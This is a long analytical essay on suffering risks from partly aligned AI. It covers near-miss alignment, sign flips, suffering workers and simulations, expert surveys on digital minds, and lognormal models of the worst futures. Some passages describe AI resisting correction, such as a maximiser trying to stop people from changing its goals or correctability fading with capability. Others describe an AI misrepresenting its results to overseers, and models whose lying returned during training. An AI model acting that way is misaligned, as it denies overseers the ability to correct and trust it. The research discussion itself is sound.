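Expected suffering may peak closer to full alignment than the chance of a dystopia does, because an AI that cares more about minds will probably spend more on them. Suppose the partly aligned AI gives people 0.1% of its resources, and the nearly aligned AI gives them half. If a dystopia contains the same amount of suffering per unit of resources in both cases, expected suffering is proportional to 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.00015 for the partly aligned AI (second row) and 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 for the nearly aligned AI (third row). The nearly aligned AI therefore produces more than 250 times as much expected suffering, even though it is less likely to lead to a dystopia.

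Tomasik's curve covers only near misses, so it doesn't show which kind of AI would cause the most suffering. He thinks it isn't obvious that a near miss is worse than a wide miss, such as a paperclip AI, or than no miss at all. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might share enough of our values to avoid causing the worst agonies, like torture or being eaten alive. A paperclip AI wouldn't hold back from simulating people in unbearable pain if that helped it with some calculation. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what sentience is and create much less of it than a fully aligned AI would. The people who give a fully aligned AI its values may also have moral flaws.

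On the other hand, he thinks sign flips, and more realistic errors close to them, could be so devastating that they make near misses the most dangerous category even if they are quite unlikely. He doesn't have a firm opinion on which consideration outweighs the other.

### Why overlap with human values cuts both ways

Soares made a related point when he compared misaligned AIs with aliens. A random alien species might create a worse future than a random AI because it shares more of our values, and so is more likely to push things we care about to an extreme, good or bad. He therefore expected conscious aliens to produce both the best and the worst non-human futures, though he still guessed that shared values help on average.

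The LessWrong user who dismissed worst-case hell in a reply considered a weak dystopia unlikely, but similarly conceded that it becomes more likely as alignment progresses, especially if people manage to make an AI care about humans specifically. Neither Soares nor this user relied on Tomasik's curve. But the user borrowed Soares's scale and pointed to his other posts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent arguments would be. Both thought alignment was worth solving despite this risk.

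Tomasik uses paperclips to illustrate a further asymmetry in the case of suffering. Most futures contain hardly any paperclips, so an AI that was meant to maximise them but minimised them instead could destroy only a few. An AI that was meant to minimise suffering but maximised it could do far more damage. Suppose that the future would by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. An AI that minimised suffering perfectly would remove that millionth, while one that maximised it by mistake would add almost all the rest. On this calculation, giving an AI values that oppose suffering does more expected harm than good if the chance of such a reversal is above 1 in a million.

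The illustrative sign-flip estimate of 1 in 17,000 is about 60 times that threshold. But the millionth is also only an example, and if the default were a thousandth, the same estimate would be well below the threshold. Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering does a lot of good among people who can research these questions, but he is less sure about explicitly writing it into an AI.

The choice of goal also matters for less extreme errors. An AI whose only goal was to prevent suffering would have no reason to fill the universe with happy minds, so it wouldn't create misconfigured ones in the attempt.

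### How wide the dangerous middle is

The curve would matter little if only a tiny range of AIs kept people alive without treating them well. Soares thinks the range is small. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that making a superintelligence care about humans even slightly, in a way that lasts after it reflects on its values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. On that view, most failed attempts at alignment end in extinction.

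The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for it to spare them. Humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its own resources, about $100 a year, on many minor goals, such as treating fictional characters well. He put the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people closer to 50% than to 99%.

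Soares replied that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but that it would then build an optimised facsimile of them, which he doesn't count as survival. If the facsimile can feel, and the AI has optimised it for something other than the facsimile's welfare, the result is close to MisconfiguredMinds, which matters a great deal for the middle of the curve. But Christiano wasn't arguing that people spared by an AI would be miserable, and a planet left alone could be a decent place to live.

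*Pessimistic Shard Theory* suggests that there is a wide range of outcomes between no alignment and full alignment. Shard theory holds that training gives an AI many separate drives, or shards, that bargain with one another, and that some of them will probably resemble human values. Partial alignment would then happen without extra effort, while full alignment would still take work. The post argues that most of what an AI could do with living people is bad for them. This step is weak because it counts possibilities without considering how likely each one is. Most ways of arranging furniture in a house are terrible, for example, but people rarely choose them.

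Some commenters objected that an AI this advanced could easily abolish hunger and disease, and that a world where it merely refused to let suffering people die might still be good on balance. The post's author replied that an AI with other goals would use people's bodies and surroundings for those goals, as in the diamond example. The author guessed that giving a random human godlike power would lead to an s-risk 40% of the time, but only about 5% of the time if an AI first worked out what that person would want after ideal reflection. Neither number comes from data, but if the gap between them is real, even ordinary human values could be a near miss if nobody had time to think them over.

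In another LessWrong exchange, two people argued about how likely misalignment is if humanity survives. Let A be the chance of full alignment, and let e be the chance that people survive a misaligned AI. Then

chance of misalignment, given survival = (1 − A) × e / [(1 − A) × e + A]

If A is 0.2 and e is 0.05, this is about 17%. If A is only 0.01, it rises to 83%. People who think full alignment is very unlikely should therefore expect that if humanity survives, it will live under a partly aligned AI, even if they think few misaligned AIs would keep anyone alive. A near miss is still unlikely overall. In the second case, the chance of surviving under a misaligned AI is only about 5%, and some of those futures would be good.

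### What heavy optimisation does to partly human goals

Even if an AI starts out with partly human goals, heavy optimisation may make them no longer resemble ours. *If Anyone Builds It* uses environmentalists as an analogy. People who want to preserve nature would probably still remove some of its horrors if they could, such as parasites that eat their hosts alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people in the same way, to suit preferences we don't share.

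The page also considers an AI that wants "free people getting what they want" and spends a billionth of the universe on it. It might satisfy our wishes for revenge as well as love. It might count nearly all life forms as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might upload everyone to a simulated world and leave them alone, so that the first people to master the system become permanent dictators. The nematode paradise needn't contain any suffering, but the other two outcomes could easily be weak dystopias. None of these is a prediction, since the page expects that an AI's goals will never come this close to ours.

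*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) uses a mathematical model in which a person gives an AI a goal that includes some of the things they value but leaves out others. The paper derives the exact conditions under which the omission can cause an arbitrarily large loss. For example, suppose that an AI's goal includes the number of people but leaves out their pain. If it can always support one more person by letting everyone suffer a bit more, it will keep doing so.

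The newer *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds that catastrophe remains possible in simple models even when researchers can enforce strong guarantees about alignment. It doesn't estimate how probable catastrophe is, because that would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible goal. Assuming that simpler goals are more likely doesn't solve this, because the estimate could be almost anything depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

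These results also concern lost value in general, which includes extinction. If optimisation destroys all resemblance to human values, the likely result is a universe of molecular junk, as predicted in the LessWrong reply. A weak dystopia requires an AI with goals that are close enough to ours to keep sentient beings alive but that leave out what makes those lives worth living. The fragility of human values is therefore a strong reason to doubt that partial alignment will go well, but a much weaker reason to expect it to end in suffering.

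A less forceful optimiser might do better. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* suggests quantilizers, which choose at random from a set of fairly good actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Such an AI might be easier to redirect when people discover a mistake in its goals, whereas a maximiser could try to stop them from changing it.

### Correcting a near miss

People wouldn't need to get an AI's values right on the first try if the AI let them correct it. *Pessimistic Shard Theory* considers an AI that takes small, specific instructions and gets quick feedback on each one. Its author likes the idea but doesn't know how to build such an AI with current techniques. The AI might misunderstand the feedback, and if it only takes small steps, it might be too weak to stop other people from building something more dangerous. The author expects training to produce an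 AI that occasionally asks for guidance but has shallow moral rules. For example, it would ruin its suit to save a drowning child but refuse to let a suffering child die.

If Anyone Builds It says that an AI's willingness to accept correction matters much more than getting every value right, but that this willingness probably would not last as the AI becomes more capable. However, skill at alignment and skill at keeping an AI correctable probably go together. The page notes that engineers who could give an AI every good value except novelty would almost certainly also be able to keep it from acting on its own before they finished work on its values.

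This would change the shape of the curve. Suppose people have a 20% chance of noticing and fixing a near miss at the partial level in the table and a 90% chance at the nearly complete level. The chance of a weak dystopia then falls from 15% to 12% at the partial level and from 8% to 0.8% at the nearly complete level. With the same shares of resources as before, the nearly aligned AI still accounts for more than 30 times as much expected suffering as the partially aligned one. Correction would therefore have to be extremely reliable to make the nearly complete level safer than the partial level.

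People also need to see the problem before they can correct it. Misconfigured minds might insist that they are happy, or live in computers that nobody inspects. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows that continued human interaction can in theory guarantee a benefit if people implement it correctly, but an AI that misrepresents its results would break that condition.

### What current models reveal about the middle

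Today's AIs start away from the paperclip end of the curve. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Garriga-Alonso says training on human data produces something that "understands human values fairly innately now". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that models inherit many humanlike motivations from this training. But an AI can know what people value without caring about it, and one that understands suffering could use that knowledge for any purpose.

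In a forum debate about whether AI safety work could increase s-risks, one participant compared alignment to darts. The bullseye is a good future, some other parts of the board are terrible, and a dart that misses the board scores zero. They argued that developers will hit the board anyway, because everyone wants an AI that does roughly what they ask, so better aim can only help. Another participant wasn't convinced, because an AI nearer the bullseye may also create more minds and give its rivals more reason to threaten those minds. Current models start out humanlike, which supports the claim that developers will hit the board but doesn't settle whether every step towards the bullseye is safer.

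Some recent experiments test whether teaching a model one value improves others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution with arbitrary preferences, such as for certain cheeses and American companies. The trained models learned these preferences almost perfectly, could cite the motives they had been taught, and cheated less on some tasks. But in a test of harmful behaviour by AI agents, two versions did somewhat worse than the original model and a third did about the same. Lying fell early in training, then returned almost to its original rate.

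So a model can learn exactly the values its developers specify while its other conduct stays the same or gets slightly worse. A near miss requires this pattern, though here the scale was harmless and none of the models became broadly malicious.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives more encouraging evidence on whether a value survives in new situations. Models with 9 to 31 billion parameters that were trained to be risk-averse stayed risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. The amount of training text mattered most. The paper leaves open whether the models' preferences are coherent enough for people to make reliable bargains with such an AI.

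*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) offers a way to map these effects. It trains models on one value at a time and measures how each changes their adherence to many others. Developers could use the resulting table of every value's effect on every other to look for pairs in which strengthening one value weakens another. For example, a stronger wish to keep people alive might make a model care less about their pain.

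All these experiments measure what models do when they have few options. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice. It may behave well for reasons that no longer apply once it can reshape the world.

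## Estimating suffering as a by-product of other goals

The usual candidates for a weak dystopia are Baumann's incidental s-risks, in which suffering is a by-product of some other goal. Their probability depends on who or what is in control. A misaligned AI would give no weight to anyone's pain, but it might also have little use for minds. People with an aligned AI would have many uses for them, and people have often ignored suffering when that was convenient.

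### Why most goals leave no room for people

The LessWrong user who dismissed worst-case hell also expected a misaligned AI to cause extinction rather than a weak dystopia. They argued that a superintelligence would look for the state of the world that scores highest by its goal and rearrange matter to come close to it. People would survive only if keeping them alive were the best possible use of their atoms and the energy they need, which would be true for very few goals.

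Suppose an AI's goal is to make as many correct predictions as it can. Clocks are easier to predict than people and take far fewer resources to run, so this AI would do best in a universe full of clocks. An AI whose goal is to receive messages of approval would do best by building machines that send them. The user expected such extremes even from AIs whose developers had tried to patch their values.

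This is a good argument that people would not survive, unless the AI is aligned well enough to keep them alive. It is weaker as an argument about minds in general. If a goal requires something that approves or obeys, a very simple mind might meet that requirement with the fewest resources, and nobody knows whether such a mind would feel anything.

The argument also covers only the AI's final goals. An AI whose only final goal was to make paperclips would still need workers, planners and models of the world for as long as it kept expanding.

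### Whether a misaligned AI would feel anything

Soares guesses, with about 90% confidence, that fewer than 1% of random superintelligences would be conscious. He argues that a system can be extremely good at reaching goals without any inner life. He illustrates this with an imaginary time machine that tries a random series of actions and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. From the outside, the machine would look like a brilliant planner, but it doesn't plan, learn or think, so there is no reason to suppose that it feels.

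It would be a mistake to conclude that a misaligned AI has less than a 1% chance of being conscious. Soares explains that he doesn't expect a few conscious AIs scattered among many unconscious ones. He thinks almost none would be conscious, but he isn't sure that his view of consciousness is right. If he is wrong, half of them might be. The chance for any one AI would then be at most

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059

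or about 6%, and most of that comes from the possibility that he is wrong. A superintelligence would probably run as a great many copies, so if it did suffer, its own suffering could be an s-risk.

### Workers that suffer

Sotala and Gloor are more worried about the minds that an AI might build. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest way to do so. An AI that builds robots or software agents might therefore make them able to feel pain if that made them work better. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala* (2018), Sotala contrasts human society, where many people campaign against factory farms, with a world run by an indifferent AI, where there might be nobody to object to suffering.

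The workers might also have little pleasure to make up for their pain. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory in which negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers might find fear useful but have no use for workers developing their own skills and friendships.

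This is speculative because it applies a theory of human emotions to minds that an engineer would design from scratch. Evolution could only modify existing animals, but a superintelligence could give its workers a plain error signal, a number they use to correct their behavior. If Soares is right about consciousness, such a signal needn't cause suffering.

There is some evidence that even people can register pain without suffering. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Sotala mentions pain asymbolia, a condition in which people recognise pain but don't mind it. It can follow a brain injury or certain painkillers. But for a pain signal without suffering to replace suffering in a worker, it would have to guide behaviour as well as suffering does.

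The amount of suffering depends above all on how simple a suffering mind can be. Brian Tomasik has suggested that any negative feedback might involve some suffering. If so, almost every superintelligence would contain an enormous amount of suffering, because almost any system that learns or controls a machine uses negative feedback. If suffering instead requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, an AI might never create any by accident. People could therefore agree on what a misaligned AI would do but disagree on whether the result is an s-risk.

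### Simulations that suffer

An AI might also simulate minds to learn from them. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". Sotala and Gloor give the example of an AI that places simulated people in different situations to study human psychology and then deletes them. An AI might also replay the evolution of life on Earth to estimate how common alien civilisations are, which could repeat all the suffering of wild animals.

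The LessWrong user agreed that such simulations would probably be bad for the minds in them, but did not consider them a notable s-risk because they would use a small part of the AI's computing power and would not run for very long. Once the AI understood human psychology, it would have no reason to keep studying it.

That is plausible, but a project that is small and brief for a superintelligence could still be astronomical by our standards. Suppose that it used a billionth of the computing power available around one star for a year. At 10²⁵ minds per star, that would be 10¹⁶ years of life, or 2,500 times as many as all humans so far have lived. If one in a thousand of those years were miserable, the misery would last more than twice as long as all human lives so far combined.

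Some questions also take many simulations to answer. If intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in a million, an AI would need about 100 million runs to measure that rate to within 10%. If each run included every animal that could feel, the project would contain 100 million times the suffering in Earth's history. However, a superintelligence would have good reason to leave out most of that detail. Weather forecasters don't simulate every molecule of air, and an AI estimating how often intelligence evolves might not need to simulate nervous systems at all.

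The reply is much less convincing for workers, because an AI needs them for as long as it keeps expanding. If they suffer, their suffering will continue throughout the expansion.

Either kind of suffering would probably make the future worse than nothing, because a universe of paperclips contains no happy minds to weigh against it. The definitions of the seven bins make even one cruel simulation followed by eternal paperclips a weak dystopia. Most people would call that extinction, so anyone who estimates the probability of a weak dystopia under a misaligned AI should say how much suffering they mean.

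### How human indifference could grow

If alignment works, the AI does what people want, and people may want things that happen to cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor point to two precedents. Better ships made possible the transatlantic slave trade, which carried close to 12 million Africans into slavery. Industrial methods made factory farming possible, and in 2012 people slaughtered an estimated 68 billion animals for food. Most people who buy meat want it to be cheap and don't want animals to suffer, but the cheapest known way to produce meat involves suffering.

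The same history can support a more hopeful view. Sotala and Gloor discuss Ben West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". People accept cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want, so a better technology can end it. Machines reduced the demand for forced labour, and meat grown from cells could reduce the demand for farmed animals if it becomes cheaper than raising them.

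Animal farming is unlikely to fill the galaxy, as West argues, because feeding an animal for months to get some of its muscle is wasteful, and a civilisation with superintelligence could surely do better. Some people might still insist on real animals, and an AI could protect that preference permanently. The Center for Reducing Suffering found that AI governance systematically excludes the interests of animals. The few governance documents that mention animals usually treat them as a resource for people or as part of an ecosystem. The center worries that AI could make animal suffering more intense, longer or more widespread, and also irreversible.

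People who settle other planets might also spread wild animals, because they love nature and want forests and grasslands there. Those animals would face hunger, parasites and predators. Greater efficiency would not eliminate this suffering, because the wild animals are part of what the settlers want. An aligned AI might be able to design ecosystems with less suffering, but somebody would have to ask for them, and many people think nature should be left as it is.

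Digital minds could far outnumber animals on planets. The estimate of 10²⁵ minds around one star is more than a hundred trillion times the number of animals people slaughtered in 2012. West's argument is also least certain for digital minds, because nobody knows whether the cheapest digital worker would be happy.

Bostrom imagines a future in which most minds are uploaded brains that work without rest. He points out that anxious or unhappy uploads might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson also expects uploads to spend most of their time working, but thinks they would generally be happy. Sotala and Gloor object that his optimism depends on a lucky match between what makes uploads productive and what is good for them.

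If miserable workers happened to be more productive, competition would make their suffering hard to end. A company that used them to grow 1% faster per year than a kinder rival of the same initial size would be about 21,000 times as large as that rival after 1,000 years. Almost everyone could dislike this and still be unable to stop it. A single authority, such as an aligned superintelligence with no rivals, could forbid the practice, but only if it cared about digital minds.

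Entertainment might add to the number of suffering minds. Players of today's computer games routinely kill thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If future opponents could feel, a popular game might contain many more suffering minds than players.

Even an AI devoted to happiness could cause suffering to avoid delay. Bostrom once estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. Sotala and Gloor imagine a utilitarian AI that accepts this estimate and has to choose between robots that suffer and robots that don't suffer but would take longer to design. If designing the second kind took an extra year, the delay would lose about 3 × 10²¹ potential lives, so the AI would probably build the robots that suffer.

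None of this means that the bad would outweigh the good. Sotala and Gloor report an argument by Carl Shulman that a civilisation might devote some of its resources to producing as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy. Suppose that miserable workers use 99% of the resources and have a value of −1 per unit, while minds designed for bliss use the other 1% and have a value of +1,000. The total is then

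0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.01

and the future is good on balance. This assumes that pleasure can be as intense as suffering and that the two can cancel out, which people with a suffering-focused view often deny. It also requires somebody to build the blissful minds. But it shows that the fate of most minds doesn't always decide whether a future is better than nothing.

### Aligned AI with flawed values

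In July 2026, jonleighton and david-veldran (2026), in *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, argued that discussions of AI safety have overlooked much of this danger. In their view, the underlying problem is one of values rather than technology, because societies don't give enough priority to preventing suffering. They sort the risks into three categories:

| Category | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Human misuse of AI | Government surveillance, repression and punishment; autonomous weapons and cyber or biological warfare; unemployment and inequality from automated labour; algorithmic surveillance at work; products that exploit addiction and other vulnerabilities; more efficient factory farming; AI systems that suffer as a by-product; bioweapons, cyberattacks and disinformation by individuals or small groups |
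| Uncontrolled misaligned AI | Exploiting humans as resources; suffering as a side effect of other goals; inflicting suffering for compliance or deterrence; retaliation; gradual human disempowerment; killing humans as obstacles or raw material; "benevolent" elimination of all sentient life |
| Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values | Locking in the status quo; optimising measures that leave out suffering; replicating lives that contain severe, chronic suffering; scaling up factory farming and other cruelty to animals; expanding wild animal suffering; creating digital suffering as a by-product or as a strategy in conflicts |

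The table covers more than s-risks. Unemployment and workplace surveillance can make people miserable, but not on an astronomical scale, and an AI that eliminated all sentient life would leave nobody to suffer. The table also mixes by-products with deliberate harm, such as threats and retaliation. It gives no probabilities, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that any scenario is likely.

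The most important category for incidental suffering is the last one, which the paper considers entirely overlooked. jonleighton and david-veldran argue that aligning a powerful AI with today's values would preserve and amplify our moral blind spots, and might make them permanent. Factory farming is a strong example, because an AI that learned its values from how most people behaved in 2026 would conclude that a chicken's suffering hardly matters.

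Whether it would keep that conclusion depends on what "aligned" means. An AI aligned with what people would want on reflection might abolish factory farms, since many people who eat meat dislike how farms produce it. Sotala and Gloor expect an aligned superintelligence to avoid creating suffering workers and simulations, because most people would not want them. An AI that does what its owners ask would not have that reason to avoid them. Companies can already sell obedient AI, but nobody has shown how to build an AI that follows what people would want on reflection. The paper's concern is therefore reasonable even if its prediction of what humanity would eventually decide is wrong.

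*The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance* likewise argues that AI governance has paid comparatively little attention to suffering, but adds that AI could also help reduce suffering substantially. Neglect of a risk is a reason to study it, but it isn't evidence that the risk is large.

### What experts expect of digital minds

The best available estimates come from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), which surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 experts on AI research or policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

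The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience. Participants were asked to consider only systems with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly things can go for them.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Are digital minds possible in principle? | 90% |
| Will they ever be created? | 73% |
| Will they exist by 2030? | 20% |
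| Will they exist by 2040? | 40% |
| Will they exist by 2050? | 50% |
| Will they exist by 2100? | 65% |
| Will they arrive before an AI that matches humans at almost all valuable work? | 27.5% |

These estimates may be too high. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds likely or important were probably more willing to take part. The differences between groups are consistent with this. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was about 50% among the researchers on digital minds and the AI experts, 35% among the academics, and 15% among the forecasters. But there were only seven forecasters, so their lower median could easily be due to chance.

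Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey from the same year that offers some reassurance. AI researchers and members of the American public both gave a median estimate of 2050 for when AI will have a 50% chance of having subjective experience.

For the questions about what happens next, participants had to assume that machine learning would produce the first digital mind by 2040. Their median forecast was that within five years, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. They also expected people to create only 37% of digital minds on purpose, although one large group gave answers close to 0% and another close to 100%.

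Fifty-two participants rated how good the lives of digital minds would be, from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive). The median was 5 and the average 4.4, so participants leaned slightly towards a good outcome. A fifth expected the total welfare of digital minds to be negative ten years after the first one appeared.

The optimists argued that designers could build minds that enjoy their work, and that happy minds might be more productive or easier to sell. Digital minds might also be able to change themselves to escape bad experiences. The pessimists feared that people would treat digital minds as tools, give them no legal protection and assign them endless dull tasks. Training might also be painful if it relies on something like punishment.

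Other survey answers weaken the case for optimism. A company is unlikely to design a mind for happiness if it doesn't believe the mind can feel, and participants expected the public to significantly underestimate digital minds' capacity for welfare. Many also expected most digital minds to arise by accident. A digital mind might be able to change itself whatever others believe about it, but its owners might block this because an AI that can rewrite itself is harder to control.

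### Working through one estimate

In 2018, Sotala told the Future of Life Institute that it was impossible to give real probabilities for s-risks, though he thought that they were plausible. A chain of conditions can't remove that uncertainty, but it shows where the uncertainty lies. Suppose that people stay in control, and ask whether they will create a lasting population of miserable digital minds. This requires that digital minds exist and can feel (c), that they become astronomically numerous (n), that their lives are bad on balance (b), and that the arrangement persists (p). The probability is

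P = c × n × b × p

The survey suggests 0.73 for c. The share of participants who expected negative welfare was 0.2, which is a tempting figure for b. Nobody has measured n or p, so let them be 0.5 and 0.2. Then

0.73 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0146

or about 1.5%. There are several ways to get this wrong.

The survey's definition of a digital mind includes subjective experience, so c already covers both the existence of these minds and their ability to feel. Multiplying by another 0.5 for the chance that they feel would count feeling twice and give 0.7%, half the proper figure. Multiplying by the 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle would also be double counting.

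The value of c may be too low here. Many participants reduced their estimates because a catastrophe might prevent anyone from creating digital minds. But this chain assumes that people stay in control, which rules out many of those catastrophes. Raising c to 0.85 gives an estimate of 1.7%.

The 0.2 for b is a share of participants, not a probability. Someone who expects a mildly good outcome may still see a 25% chance of a bad one. If the four-fifths who did not expect a bad outcome all thought this, and the remaining fifth put the chance at 70%, the average would be

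0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.34

and the estimate would rise to 2.5%. The question also covered only ten years after the first digital mind, when the total might equal a few billion people. It says little about how a civilisation would treat 10²⁵ minds around each star a million years later.

The conditions also depend on one another. If digital lives are bad because hardly anyone believes that machines can feel, the same disbelief will help the arrangement last. With p at 0.5 in such cases, the original estimate becomes 3.7%. But a civilisation with superintelligence might find out what causes suffering and remove it with little effort, and then p could be much lower than 0.2.

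The most serious error is to treat the result as the chance of an s-risk or of a future worse than nothing. The chain measures neither exactly, because its result is the chance that digital lives are bad on balance. An s-risk requires only that an astronomical number of minds suffer, even if most digital minds are happy. If b becomes 0.6 for that reason, the chance of an s-risk is 4.4%. A weak dystopia requires the misery to outweigh everything good in the future, including happy humans and any minds designed for bliss. If this happens in half the cases where digital lives are bad on balance, the chance of a weak dystopia is 0.7%. These assumptions make an s-risk six times as likely as a weak dystopia.

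If people have a 50% chance of staying in control, the overall chance of a weak dystopia by this route is about 0.4%, roughly 60 times the illustrative figure for a sign flip. Even if this estimate were ten times too high, weak dystopias would still be the more probable kind, though their chance would be only 0.04%.

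## Weighing how likely each outcome is against how bad it is

In most of the illustrative estimates so far, weak dystopias are far more probable than strong ones. The usual way to compare the two is by expected suffering, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by the amount of suffering in it. By this measure, strong dystopias could still account for more suffering if they are bad enough to outweigh their lower probability.

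### The break-even point

Suppose that weak dystopias have a 5% chance and strong ones a 0.006% chance. The 5% is invented, and the 0.006% is the illustrative product for the sign-flip route. If a strong dystopia is R times as bad as the average weak one, strong dystopias hold more expected suffering when

0.00006 × R > 0.05

which means that R has to be above about 833.

On the scale where an empty universe is 0 and the worst possible universe is −100, strong dystopias outweigh weak ones only if the average weak dystopia is milder than −0.12. The next table assigns −100 to every strong dystopia.

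| Average weak dystopia | R | Strong dystopias' share of expected badness |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 10,000 | 92% |
| −0.12 | 833 | 50% |
| −1 | 100 | 11% |
| −10 | 10 | 1% |

R depends on how bad weak dystopias are on average, which can be far worse than the typical case. Suppose that weak dystopias are equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between the torture of one star's worth of minds and the −95 line. The median is then about a billionth as bad as the worst possible future, but a few enormous cases pull the average up to −2.3. That makes R about 44, whereas using the median would put it far above 833. Weak dystopias therefore account for about 19 times as much expected suffering as strong ones. Nearly 90% of the expected suffering from weak dystopias comes from the roughly 5% of them that are worse than −10.

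R also depends on how one counts intense pain. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* considers the view that badness rises faster than intensity. If it rises fast enough, no physically possible amount of milder suffering could be as bad as a single case of the most extreme kind. A slower rise can still take R past the break-even point. If badness rises with the cube of intensity, for example, pain that is ten times as intense is a thousand times as bad. This gives strong dystopias more weight relative to a galaxy of slightly unhappy people, but not relative to weak dystopias that contain equally intense torture around fewer stars.

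### How much the worst futures hold

Baumann asks a similar question without dividing dystopias into weak and strong. His extreme outcome dominance hypothesis, set out in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, is that most expected suffering lies in a small share of the worst outcomes. If S(ω) is the amount of suffering in a possible future ω, and P is the probability distribution over futures, expected suffering is

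E(S) = ∫ S(ω) dP(ω)

The integral adds up the suffering in every possible future, weighted by probability. S_α is the part of this total that comes from the worst fraction α of futures. The hypothesis might mean that the worst 1% of futures account for more than half of the total, or that the worst 5% account for more than 80%.

Baumann also suggests the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

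G = (2 / E(S)) × ∫ S_α dα − 1

with α running from 0 to 1. G is 0 if every future contains the same amount of suffering and close to 1 if a few contain nearly all of it. He suggests 0.75 as a possible threshold for the hypothesis. For comparison, he cites estimates of 0.61 to 0.68 for global income.

Suppose there is a 90% chance of 1 unit of suffering, a 9% chance of 10 units and a 1% chance of 1,000 units. Expected suffering is 0.9 + 0.9 + 10 = 11.8 units, and the worst 1% of futures account for 85% of it. The Gini coefficient is 0.90, so this example passes on both measures.

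The hypothesis can be true even if strong dystopias hardly matter. If strong dystopias have a 0.006% chance and weak dystopias have a 5% chance, strong dystopias would make up only 0.6% of the worst 1% of futures, and weak dystopias would make up the rest.

### What σ stands for

Baumann finds it plausible that the amount of suffering is a product of many independent factors, such as how well powerful groups cooperate and what they value. The logarithm of a product is a sum, and a sum of many independent factors tends towards a bell curve. The amount itself then follows a lognormal distribution, and its Gini coefficient is

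G = erf(σ/2)

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the bell curve. The parameter σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the amount of suffering. It measures how widely futures differ, and says nothing about how bad they are on average. About two-thirds of futures lie within a factor of e^σ of the median.

One can also work out the share held by the worst 1%. The appendix to *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data* (2019), a statistics paper, gives the share that the lowest fraction p of a lognormal distribution holds as Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − σ). Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. Only 1% of that curve lies above 2.326, so the worst 1% of futures hold

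1 − Φ(2.326 − σ) = Φ(σ − 2.326)

| σ | Two-thirds of futures lie within | Gini coefficient | Share of the worst 1% | Share of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times the median, up or down | 0.52 | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 0.84 | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | 20 times | 0.97 | 75% | 91% |

Baumann's tests give different results in the middle of this table. The Gini coefficient passes 0.75 when σ reaches about 1.63, but the worst 1% don't account for half of expected suffering until σ reaches about 2.33. If σ is 2, he could call the hypothesis true by the first test or false by the second.

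American wealth is distributed roughly like a lognormal with a σ of 2. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*, the richest 1% of Americans held 35% of the wealth in 2007, the next 4% held 27%, and the bottom 60% held less than 5%. The corresponding lognormal shares are 37%, 27% and 4%. The article points out that the richest 1% are still more than three million people who got rich in many different ways. Likewise, the worst 1% of futures could have many different causes. Word frequencies show a similar pattern. The 135 most common words made up half of a large sample of American English, but 135 is still a lot of words. A heavy tail is a reason to neglect the mildest futures, but not enough reason to concentrate on one or two scenarios.

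Nobody has measured σ for the future. Baumann doubts that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude across possible futures. If 95% of futures fall within a range that wide, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1% account for 88% of expected suffering. If 99.7% do, σ is about 2.3 and the worst 1% account for 49%. A spread at the upper end of what he considers plausible would therefore support the hypothesis better than his cautious tone suggests.

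The assumption of independence matters too. Four independent factors, each with a σ of 1, give a combined σ of √4, or 2. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same bad values cause both conflict and cruelty, the combined σ is √10, or about 3.2. The share of the worst 1% then rises from 37% to 80%.

The worst 1% of futures also account for a larger share of expected suffering if some futures contain no suffering, which a lognormal distribution doesn't allow for. If four-fifths of futures end in extinction with nobody left to suffer, the worst 1% of all futures are the worst 5% of the rest, and with σ at 2 they account for 64% of expected suffering. But a lognormal distribution has no upper limit, while physics presumably imposes one, so the formula overstates the share when it includes futures worse than physics allows.

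### Wars, disasters and crime

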